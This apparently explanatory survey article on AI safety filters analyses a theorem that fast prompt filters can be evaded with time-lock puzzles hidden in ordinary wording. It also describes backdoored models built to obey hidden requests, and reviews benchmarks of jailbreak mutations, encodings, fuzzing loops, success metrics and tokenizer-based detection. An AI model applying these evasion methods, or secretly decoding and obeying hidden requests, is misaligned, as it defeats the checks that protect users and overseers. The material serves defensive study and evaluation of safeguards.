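Developers can close the skill gap for each encoding they know about. The time gap is harder to remove because a filter runs on every request, so it has to use much less compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator with a safe filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model. The operator would also need a way to ensure that such a powerful filter was safe.

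### A puzzle with no known shortcut

To prove anything about the time gap, Ball and colleagues needed a task that takes a known amount of work, no matter how clever the solver is. The cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Wagner had already designed one in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996). They wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed, which they described as sending information into the future.

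The puzzle starts with two prime numbers, which its maker multiplies to get a number N. The solver takes a starting number, squares it, divides by N and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. With the primes 7 and 11, N is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings give:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

In the third step, 16 squared is 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. The solution is 16. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand processors would finish no sooner than one.

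The maker has a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If N is the product of two different primes p and q, and a number shares no factor with N, the remainders of its powers after division by N repeat every (p − 1) × (q − 1) powers, which here is 6 × 10 = 60. The maker can divide 1,024 by 60, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. For a puzzle with a trillion squarings and an N of about 600 digits, the shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications.

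The toy puzzle is easy to break because anyone can factor 77 and the results soon start repeating. Real puzzles use an N too large to factor by any known practical method, and a solver has no realistic chance of reaching a repeat. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle with a 616-digit N and about 80 trillion squarings. He expected it to take around 35 years, but a programmer solved it in 2019.

According to *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026), most software puzzles fix the number of steps, not the time they take, so faster hardware solves them sooner. This matters less when comparing a filter with a model, since a faster chip could speed up both.

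Nobody has proved that there is no faster way to do repeated squaring. Ball and colleagues treat this as an assumption supported by decades of experience. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break this puzzle, although cryptographers have proposed others that might resist one.

### Hiding the puzzle in an ordinary message

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the puzzle's solution as the key and sends the puzzle along with the encrypted text. A model that completes all the squarings gets the key and can read the request, but a filter that has to stop earlier doesn't get the key.

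A message full of random-looking digits would attract attention, so Ball and colleagues hide the digits in the wording of an ordinary prompt. Suppose the café's customers begin with "Hi" or "Hello", order green or black tea, and end with "please" or "thanks", choosing each option half the time. An attacker can use three hidden bits to make these choices, with 0 for the first option and 1 for the second. "Hello, a black tea, please" carries the bits 110, but an innocent customer could have sent the same message. If the hidden bits look random, the attacker's messages contain each option as often as everyone else's.

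Real word choices are rarely so even. If three-quarters of customers order green tea, a program can imitate them by drawing two random bits and choosing green for three of the four possible results. But someone who reads "green tea" can't tell which of the three results the program drew. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the unused randomness over to later choices, so the model can eventually recover every bit.

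### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers any source of innocent prompts that vary enough. For each source, there is a language model and an attacker who can prompt it to produce harmful answers while working about as quickly as the source. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from the innocent ones.

The formal version uses two numbers. The security parameter λ sets the size of the numbers in the puzzle, and t is the number of squarings. It also involves two models, an ordinary one called M and a special one, M′, that Ball and colleagues construct from it. The main conditions are:

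- The innocent prompts have an entropy at least polynomial in λ. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. If the café's customers only ever sent five different messages, an attacker would have no room to hide a puzzle.
- M takes a number of steps per token at most proportional to t. M′ may take longer by a factor polynomial in λ.
- The filter's running time is o(t^ε) for a fixed ε between 0 and 1, which means that it becomes negligible compared with t^ε as t grows.
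- Nobody can substantially speed up the repeated squaring without knowing the factors of N.

Under these conditions, M′ answers the disguised prompt almost exactly as M would answer the harmful request in plain form. On innocent prompts, M′ behaves like M except with probability at most λ^(−c), where c is a positive constant, so testing with ordinary prompts is unlikely to expose the difference. The filter's advantage, the difference between how often it rejects disguised and innocent prompts, has a bound of the same form. The filter can still block the disguised prompts by rejecting every prompt, including the innocent ones.

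The third condition requires the filter to be enormously faster than the model. If ε were 1/2 and t were a million, t^ε would be 1,000. A filter that took 100,000 steps, a tenth of the number of squarings, would be far outside the range the theorem covers. These numbers are only illustrative, because the theorem describes what happens as t grows, and Ball and colleagues prove that a suitable ε exists without giving its value. But the theorem doesn't rule out a reliable filter that needs a tenth as much computation as the model.

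### A model made for the proof

M′ searches every prompt for hidden bits, carries out the squarings and obeys any request that it recovers. If it recovers nothing, it answers the visible prompt. In the 2025 proof, M′ also uses a list of harmful prompts to check whether the decoding worked. No developer has a reason to build such a model, and the theorem doesn't show that any existing model behaves this way.

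Ball and colleagues concede that M′ may look contrived, but they note that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) make their other argument in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the later version of the paper. An outside body that filters a model without access to its internals needs a filter that works whatever those internals are. One model that defeats every fast filter is therefore enough to show that no fast filter can meet this requirement.

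This argument is convincing for a regulator that must approve a model it can't inspect. It is weaker for a company that filters its own model and has good reason to think the model contains no hidden puzzle-solver. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes too far in presenting the result as proof that every filter-based protection can be bypassed. The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular filter fails with a particular model.

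Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for models built to help the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, a filter fails even when it has more time than the model. This holds for any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for practical computation. These results describe sabotage by whoever built the model rather than ordinary jailbreaks.

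A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. If the café's filter changed every "Hello" to "Hi", it would erase one hidden bit from each message without affecting anyone's order. Ball and colleagues show that rewriting also fails if the attacker can hide the bits so that they survive the changes. Designers of watermarks for AI-written text face the same problem, since their marks must survive editing. No watermark yet survives every edit that preserves meaning, so the result applies only to limited kinds of rewriting.

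### Checking the answer instead

The theorem is about prompts, so an operator can still check the model's output. If M′ recovers a hidden question about teapots and answers it in plain English, the café's word list will match "teapot" in the answer.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters. For every model M, they construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from M's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The measure represents the consequences of using the answer, which can take far longer to discover than any filter can delay the answer. The puzzle is now in the answer, and the recipient can spend days solving it. This time-lock construction does not require the user and the model to share a secret, as an earlier one by Glukhov and colleagues did.

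Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem matters for answers that are hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. It gives little reason to doubt a filter that looks for plain instructions on a forbidden subject.

### Fourteen filters and three encodings

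Fairoze and colleagues tested how well 14 publicly downloadable models filter encoded text. The models range from a version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 with 22 million parameters to two DeepSeek models with 671 billion. Eight are specialised classifiers that give a verdict immediately. The rest are general language models prompted to act as filters, and versions of Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

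The researchers set each filter's threshold using 3,930 ordinary prompts, half of them jailbreaks and half harmless requests. They then tested the filters on harmful requests in several forms, including three encodings, with 4,000 prompts per form. Two of the encodings are laborious to decode, one because it requires many small steps and the other because it makes the text very long.

The table below shows eight of the 14 entries. Scores are averages on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), and a filter flags a prompt only if its score exceeds the threshold.

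| Filter | Parameters | Threshold | Score, many steps | Score, long text | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 184 million | 0.497 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 6 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 86 million | 0.998 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 277 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard, instant | 8 billion | 0.693 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 68 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard, reasoning | 8 billion | 0.811 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 579 ms |
| Qwen3, instant | 32 billion | 0.950 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 796 ms |
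| Qwen3, reasoning | 32 billion | 0.930 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1,463 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 0.850 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 47 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.950 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 3,486 ms |

Of the eight filters in the table, only DeepSeek-R1 had average scores that reached its threshold on both laborious encodings. It took an average of 3,486 milliseconds per prompt, about 74 times as long as DeepSeek-V3, which missed the encoded prompts. R1 is based on V3 and is the same size. The main difference is that R1 reasons first, writing an average of 2,396 tokens per prompt compared with 23 for V3. Fairoze and colleagues report that the laborious encodings required tens of thousands of tokens, so the delay on those prompts was probably much longer than average.

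The scores are averages, so they don't show what share of the prompts R1 would flag. An average of 0.95 could mean that R1 gave 95% of the prompts a score of 1 and the rest 0, or that it gave half of them 0.94 and half 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, it would flag 95% of the prompts in the first case and only half in the second. On the remaining encoding, R1 averaged 0.85, which is below its threshold. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support Fairoze and colleagues' statement that R1 detects all the attacks.

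Thresholds also vary so much that the same score can be above one filter's threshold and below another's. The first version of Llama Prompt Guard averaged 0.99 on the many-step encoding, just below its threshold of 0.9999. A filter from Protect AI had a threshold of 0.0036, so its averages of 0.99 on the long text and 0.01 on the many-step encoding were both above it.

The comparison of V3 and R1 suggests that a filter is limited by time, but R1 also had extra training in reasoning, so the two may also differ in skill. Qwen3 and YuFeng-XGuard offer a cleaner comparison because each ran with and without reasoning. Qwen3's scores rose when it reasoned but stayed far below the threshold. The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard took more than eight times as long when it reasoned and did slightly worse. Extra time helps only a model that can use it to decode the text, so a filter may need both more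 time and more skill.

PIGuard's result is harder to reconcile with the theory. It scored the many-step encoding well above its threshold in only 6 milliseconds, so it almost certainly didn't decode the text and probably reacted to the prompt's unusual appearance. A filter can catch practical encodings this way because they look encoded, but this wouldn't work on the theorem's disguised prompts, which look like ordinary orders for tea.

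But encoded prompts can be harmless. The test contained no harmless requests in the same encodings, so it didn't measure how many false positives such a filter would produce. An operator could send suspicious prompts to a slower classifier instead of blocking them, as some cascades do. Fairoze and colleagues doubt that the fast stage would recognise suspicious prompts, but PIGuard did so for one of the three encodings.

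The times are only a rough guide to how much computation each model needs. Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters, took longer than DeepSeek-V3, which is almost 8,000 times as large, so the hardware and the way the researchers ran each model must have strongly affected the times. A delay of several seconds would still be far above the 100-millisecond limit that *Persona Guardrail* sets for most calls.

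### Commercial systems and a second test

Fairoze and colleagues also report that encoded requests got harmful answers from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral's chat services in at least 11 of 12 cases. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted, but they often started to write a harmful answer before removing it. The researchers attribute this to layered defences that include output filtering, which they inferred from the outside because the companies don't publish the full design of their safeguards. If they are right, the input filters and refusal training missed many of these requests and the output filter caught them, perhaps after the user had read the first lines. The developers have since released newer models.

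Ball and colleagues ran a smaller test for the 2026 version of their paper, giving two filters 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and then in five encodings, including Morse. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, let through 34% of the plain prompts and between 66% and 88% of the encoded ones. Google's ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, let through 79% of the plain prompts and between 78% and 92% of the encoded ones, so encoding made little difference to a filter that already missed most plain prompts.

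Ball and colleagues present these results as support for the theorem, but a lack of skill in the filters would explain them equally well. Both filters give a verdict without reasoning first, and the test didn't measure what they could do with more time. Ball and colleagues also ran the two filters on the answers to the plain prompts that had passed. The filters let through 59% to 90% of those answers, depending on the filter and the model. These rates include any harmless answers, so they don't measure how much harmful text escaped.

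### Whether judgement can be separate from intelligence

Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They compare a filtered model to a brain in a vat that does the thinking while weaker devices on either side decide what may enter and leave. In their view, the part that judges a request has to understand it as well as the part that answers it does.

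Ball and colleagues use this conclusion to criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. One proposed use is to check the actions of more autonomous systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. A possible answer is that an operator needs it to carry out tasks, which the Scientist AI is not designed to do.

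The 2026 version draws the more practical conclusion that safety needs at least as many resources as capability. The theorem about prompts doesn't establish this, because it leaves open whether a filter with a tenth of the model's resources could work. The paper's recommendation that government auditors have access to a model's weights has better support, because the proof depends on the filter being unable to examine the model's internals. Greg Gluch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that they had begun by asking whether people can align language models externally, "without understanding how they work inside".

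A check inside the model could avoid the time gap by using the decoding the model already does. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) proposes small probes that read the model's internal activity and reports that they detect harmful content with high accuracy on a range of safety benchmarks. An external filter adds delay and has access only to the prompts and answers, which the attacker also has.

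A probe wouldn't itself need to decode an encoded question about teapots. But it would help only if the model's internal activity marks the decoded question as forbidden, and Zhang and colleagues' withdrawn probe result doesn't settle whether it does.

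## How mutations are combined, scored and paid for

Getting a disguised request past the filter doesn't help an attacker if the model can't read it, refuses it or answers it badly. Few attackers succeed on the first try, so they vary the disguise, combine it with other techniques and try again, often using a program to automate the process. How successful an attack appears therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker made and what the tester counted as a success.

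### Automated testing as a loop

Programmers have long searched for faults in software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs, a method called *fuzzing*. Testers can do the same with a chat assistant, using a program that repeats these steps:

1. Seed: start with a request that the assistant refuses, such as "How do I clean a teapot?"
2. Change: alter it, for example by replacing one letter with a lookalike.
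3. Run: send the altered request to the assistant.
4. Score: rate the response.
5. Keep: if the score has improved, continue from the altered request. Otherwise go back to the previous version.

What the loop finds depends on how it scores each change. If the program checks only whether the café's filter passes the request, replacing one letter of "teapot" can score the same as replacing every letter with a random symbol, so the program may end up with gibberish. If it scores the assistant's answer instead, it will keep only changes that the model can decode. But most early attempts will then score zero, making it impossible to tell from the scores which came closest.

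The choice of seeds matters too. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) picked 264 seeds from about 12,000 prompts. They considered only prompts that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, and preferred those that most models had handled safely. If every model already answers a prompt, there is no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome, and a prompt that no model answers may be unable to draw out harmful content at all.

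Mutations can alter a prompt's characters, for example by substituting a lookalike letter, or work on its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it. *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining both kinds in automated tests of DeepSeek gave a mean success rate of 18.9%, about one percentage point higher than character changes alone.

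### Combining techniques

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran a much larger test of combined techniques in the summer of 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, including role-play, appeals to false authority and encodings, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. Unlike the loop, which adapts to the model's responses, this test used combinations that were fixed in advance.

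Each attack could contain at most one encoding or similar transformation, because chains of them tended to produce prompts that the models couldn't parse. An attacker can combine an encoding with a role-play more easily than with a second encoding.

Timm and colleagues called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per area and then tried the more promising ones on 24 others. Only combinations that succeeded at least half the time in both rounds went on to the full set.

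| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

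The tester's choices did much better than random ones, partly because the tester left out building blocks that made little difference or lowered the success rate. Adding a technique can therefore weaken an attack. Timm and colleagues don't name the building blocks that worked best, so the results don't show how much the encodings contributed.

### A 2% chance, tried a hundred times

Eighteen successes in 1,000 combinations is a rate of only 1.8%, but an attacker needs just one. If each try works with probability p and the tries are independent, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

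1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how quickly this grows when p is 0.02.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

Two studies could correctly report success rates of 2% and 87% for the same attack if they allowed different numbers of tries. A comparison of two attacks is fair only if both had the same number of tries.

The formula fails when tries are not independent. Suppose the café's assistant always answers two of 100 questions about teapots and always refuses the other 98. The success rate on the first try is again 2%, and it stays at 2% even after 100 tries per question. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to repeat the same requests and report how often each one succeeds.

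Attempts are closer to independent when each one uses a fresh random combination. At the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100 draws would include at least one universal jailbreak about 84% of the time. For the two models with no successes in 1,000 draws, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried several thousand combinations might find a universal jailbreak.

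Repeated attempts also produce more scoring mistakes. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 responses, they found that it had counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. If such errors were independent, 100 failed attempts would produce at least one false success about 90% of the time. Their requirement of success on 75% of the requests protects against this, because a few errors can't bring a failed attack up to that rate.

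But the judge also missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, where the judge missed a third, it would score about 67% and not count. Strong attacks may produce answers that are easier to judge than average, but FAR.AI's counts are probably still too low.

### Four outcomes that studies call success

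Suppose a customer sends the café's assistant 100 questions about teapots in an obscure cipher. The filter passes 90. The model decodes 40 of these correctly and misreads the other 50. It tries to answer 20 of the 40, and 5 of those answers would get a teapot clean.

| What the study counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The filter passes the text | 90% |
| The model decodes it | 40% |
| The model decodes it and doesn't refuse | 20% |
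| The answer is useful for the forbidden purpose | 5% |

The model might answer the 50 misread questions with remarks about coffee or the weather. Someone who carelessly counted every response without a refusal would include those answers and report 70%.

Hackett and colleagues' evasion rates measure only the first outcome, but Maddula separated failures of comprehension from refusals. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count an attack as successful if the model doesn't refuse, others only if it makes a real attempt to respond, and others only if the response fulfils the harmful purpose.

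*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of a set of harmful biology prompts past the company's exchange classifier, but they also reduced the models' accuracy on harmless test questions by about a third.

Even the evasion figures may overstate the danger. The set had only 25 prompts, and the classifier judged the response together with the prompt. If the model refused or wrote nonsense, the classifier may have found nothing to block, and the attempt would have counted as an evasion.

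The MLCommons benchmark gives each response two scores from 0 to 2. *Legitimization* measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and *enablement* measures whether it helps someone carry out the act. If cleaning a teapot were the harmful act, "Nobody should ever clean a teapot, but soaking it in vinegar for an hour works" would score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement. Praise for cleaning teapots, with no instructions, would score the reverse. Scorers try to decode encoded answers first, so that they don't rate an answer harmless just because it is hard to read.

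In MLCommons's tests of eight open models and eleven attacks, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Role-play and attacks that wrap a request in a set format or schema succeeded most often. This suggests that wrapping still works on some current open models, but MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret, so it is unclear how closely they resemble the JSON wrapping in earlier studies.

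Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to attack prompts than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, and refusals triggered by the form of the attack. They also found that AI judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe, which would distort the figures for both attack prompts and plain requests.

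### Partial answers and the Four-Checkpoint Framework

Many responses are neither refusals nor full answers. An assistant might say it can't discuss teapots and then mention that vinegar dissolves limescale. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tried to measure such leaks and identify which defence had failed.

The Four-Checkpoint Framework sorts defences into four checkpoints by whether they check the request or the answer, and whether they react to literal words or the intent behind them. The researchers designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 81 harmful requests in plain and altered forms, for a total of 3,312 tests.

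An AI judge rated each response from level 0 (a complete refusal) to level 3 (a full and detailed answer). Counting only level 3 as a success gave a rate of 22.6%. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also calculated a weighted rate of 52.7%, which counts a level 1 response as a third of a success and a level 2 response as two-thirds. If every response were at level 2, the gap would be even larger, with an ordinary rate of 0% and a weighted rate of 67%.

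The weights are a convention, and two-thirds of a set of instructions may not give an attacker two-thirds of the benefit, especially if the missing third contains the decisive step. The judge also received only the category of harm, not the original request. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju withheld the request so that its severity wouldn't influence the judge, but this meant the judge couldn't check whether the response served the attacker's purpose.

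This matters for techniques that turn a question around. If a customer asks how a manager could tell that someone had cleaned a teapot, the assistant might mention a smell of vinegar. That answer reveals something about cleaning teapots, but much less than instructions would.

The framework's results for mutations are easier to interpret. The table gives the weighted rates.

| Form of the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
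|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
| Letters replaced with digits and symbols | 6.6% | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Split into pieces for the model to join | 7.0% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Reworded with euphemisms | 16.5% | 15.2% | 34.2% |

Neither leetspeak nor splitting helped the attacker on any of the three models. With 81 requests, changing one refusal to a full answer moves the rate by 1.2 points, so the small drops for GPT-5 are not meaningful. The drops for Gemini equal about five full answers. Euphemisms, which change the words themselves, roughly doubled the rate for GPT-5 and Claude.

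In one reported response, Claude refused after pointing out that the user had broken the request into parts. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that altered characters make models suspicious. But they didn't test harmless requests in the same forms, so the models may have refused because of the format, as Llama 3.1 8B did with lookalike letters in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The techniques aimed at output checks had weighted rates of 51% to 87%, and Dhahbi and Thimmaraju call these defences the weakest. That conclusion is doubtful because the prompts also gave the request a respectable purpose, such as research or crime prevention, and techniques that did only this already reached 45% to 72%. The researchers also could not observe which defence had acted on a given prompt. They describe the four checkpoints as a useful abstraction, not a claim about how the systems work inside.

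### The jailbreak tax

An answer can be complete, on topic and wrong. Checking this for harmful requests takes an expert, and the correct answers are dangerous to produce. Researchers therefore put harmless exam questions through the same disguise and compare the model's score with its score on the plain questions. The relative loss is the *jailbreak tax*:

tax = (plain score − disguised score) / plain score

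Cunningham and colleagues tried two fragmentation attacks on Claude Opus 4. The attacks cut its accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, which are relative drops, or "taxes", of 56% and 34%.

The formula understates the damage on a multiple-choice test, because a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% by guessing. If only the points above 25% count, Claude lost 85% of them under the first attack and 51% under the second. (This assumes that the model guesses when it can't work out the answer, instead of giving no answer at all.)

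Zhu and colleagues summarise earlier work on the quality of jailbroken answers. Souly and colleagues' *StrongREJECT* (2024) scored answers for how specific and convincing they were. It found that many published attacks got the model to comply in form, but with worse answers than a harmless prompt would have produced.

*The Jailbreak Tax* by Nikolić and colleagues (2025) tested eight attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku and versions of Llama 3.1, using mathematics and biology questions. The tax was close to zero for some attacks, including one that gave the model many examples of compliance, but exceeded 90% for attacks in which another AI rephrased the request. The tax therefore depends heavily on what the attack does to the question.

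The definition of success can also include a quality requirement. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers, they counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many points on a checklist as an answer from a model without safeguards.

### Whether newer models lose less

Zhu and colleagues applied their 28 jailbreaks to five sets of mostly biology-related questions. For each combination of jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

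Much of the improvement came from better decoding. In a check of three models' responses, the responses that decoded a cipher correctly were also much more likely to answer well, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. So the decoding ability that exposes stronger models to disguised requests also makes their answers more useful to an attacker.

Averaged over all models, the tax was still 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a set of questions that mostly tests recall. Attacks that made the prompt longer also tended to reduce performance more. In a preliminary test on a multi-step agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Timm and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable, which overstates what these figures show.

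The average also includes attacks that don't matter, because most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. An attacker would gain nothing from their small effect on the model's accuracy. Some of the ciphers that did get past the classifiers still reduced accuracy by about a third.

The strongest attack in the study avoided the problem by leaving the question in plain text and adding other text in front of it. It got 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts past the classifier and reduced accuracy by less than 5% on the three models the classifier protects. The accuracy lost to decoding is therefore a weakness of mutations in particular, and a developer can't rely on it to limit other jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about safety assessments in general.

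All the evidence on newer models comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and harmless questions are only a stand-in for harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other companies' models but did not test any.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Success rates and test scores don't show how much harm a jailbreak could do. In early July 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. Anthropic adds up scores for four qualities:

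- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many different tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be.

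A jailbreak earns no points just for getting past a filter. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been severe, but one that does so today gains the attacker nothing because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A simple mutation could score high for discoverability, since anyone can look up how JSON escapes or lookalike letters work. Its capability gain would depend on what the model could still do with the disguised request, and therefore on the jailbreak tax. Anthropic lowers the score if repeated tries produce only a few correct answers in a hundred and it takes an expert to pick them out, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

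The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework in November 2026. Its four factors are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, according to Kumari's article *Explained* in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. They match Anthropic's four almost one for one. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. Both frameworks cover only cyberattacks, so neither rates a jailbreak that produces, say, instructions for a chemical weapon.

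### The June 2026 claim about Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, someone using the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken one of the models in FAR.AI's test, Claude Fable 5, which was Anthropic's new model at the time. The Japanese technology site @IT reported the claim in *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026), based on an account by the security news site GBHackers.

The reported methods included lookalike letters, requests spread over a long conversation, and decomposition. @IT gives no success rate, number of tries or score for answer quality. Without the number of tries, a reader can't tell a reliable method from a lucky result. Any results from decomposition would not strictly be jailbreaks, because the user combines permitted answers.

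Anthropic had not commented on the claim in detail by 15 June, when @IT published its article. In its post on the severity scale, the company invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in July doesn't refute the claim. Anthropic had redeployed the model by then, and FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks, which had to work on most requests in an area. Pliny reportedly used several cooperating AI agents, and a few striking answers would have been enough for a public announcement. To compare the two results, we would need to know which requests Pliny tried, how often each one succeeded, and how the answers compared with what an unprotected model or a search engine provides.

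## Defences that decode, detect or judge the whole exchange

A word list can't cover every disguised spelling of "teapot", but most of them look nothing like ordinary writing. The detection method that needs the least computation is to measure how unusual the text looks, without decoding it.

### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, turned the tokeniser itself into a detector. A byte-pair tokeniser gives a string its own token only if the string was common in the text it learned from. Most everyday words qualify. A word in cipher doesn't, so the tokeniser has to build it from several short pieces. The filter calculates

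characters per token = characters in the text / tokens in the text

and flags the text if the result is below a threshold.

The worked example is a 613-character passage of English, which GPT-4o's tokeniser divides into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. A Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet leaves the length unchanged but raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter passes the plain version and flags the enciphered one.

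The method needs no training and no knowledge of the cipher. It adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenise every prompt anyway. An older approach measures *perplexity*, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. This requires running a model on every prompt, and perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain prompts from disguised ones with the three small models that Zychlinski and Kainan tried.

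The main test used about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections, each disguised in five ways: the Caesar cipher, Base64, binary digits, reversed text and leetspeak. The researchers chose the best threshold for each of four tokenisers. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.8% for every combination of tokeniser and disguise, and the method worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

Even with these figures, the filter could produce a fair number of false positives. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, its accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five disguises. All four tests used the same plain prompts, so the identical results suggest that nearly all the errors were plain prompts wrongly flagged. Plain prompts made up about half of each test, which puts the false positive rate at roughly 0.8%. This estimate uses rounded figures, but it is 16 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest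 system flags.

### What the count misses and what it wrongly flags

Counting characters per token can reveal a spelled-out word, but not one split into ordinary words across messages. The toy tokeniser from earlier has single tokens for "teapot", "tea" and "pot", so "teapot" has 6 characters per token. Spelled `t-e-a-p-o-t`, it has 11 characters and 11 tokens, so the figure drops to 1. But if the customer sends "tea" in one message and "pot" in the next, each message has 3 characters per token, like any short word. The count also wouldn't detect euphemisms or the disguised prompts in Ball and colleagues' theorem, which imitate ordinary text by design.

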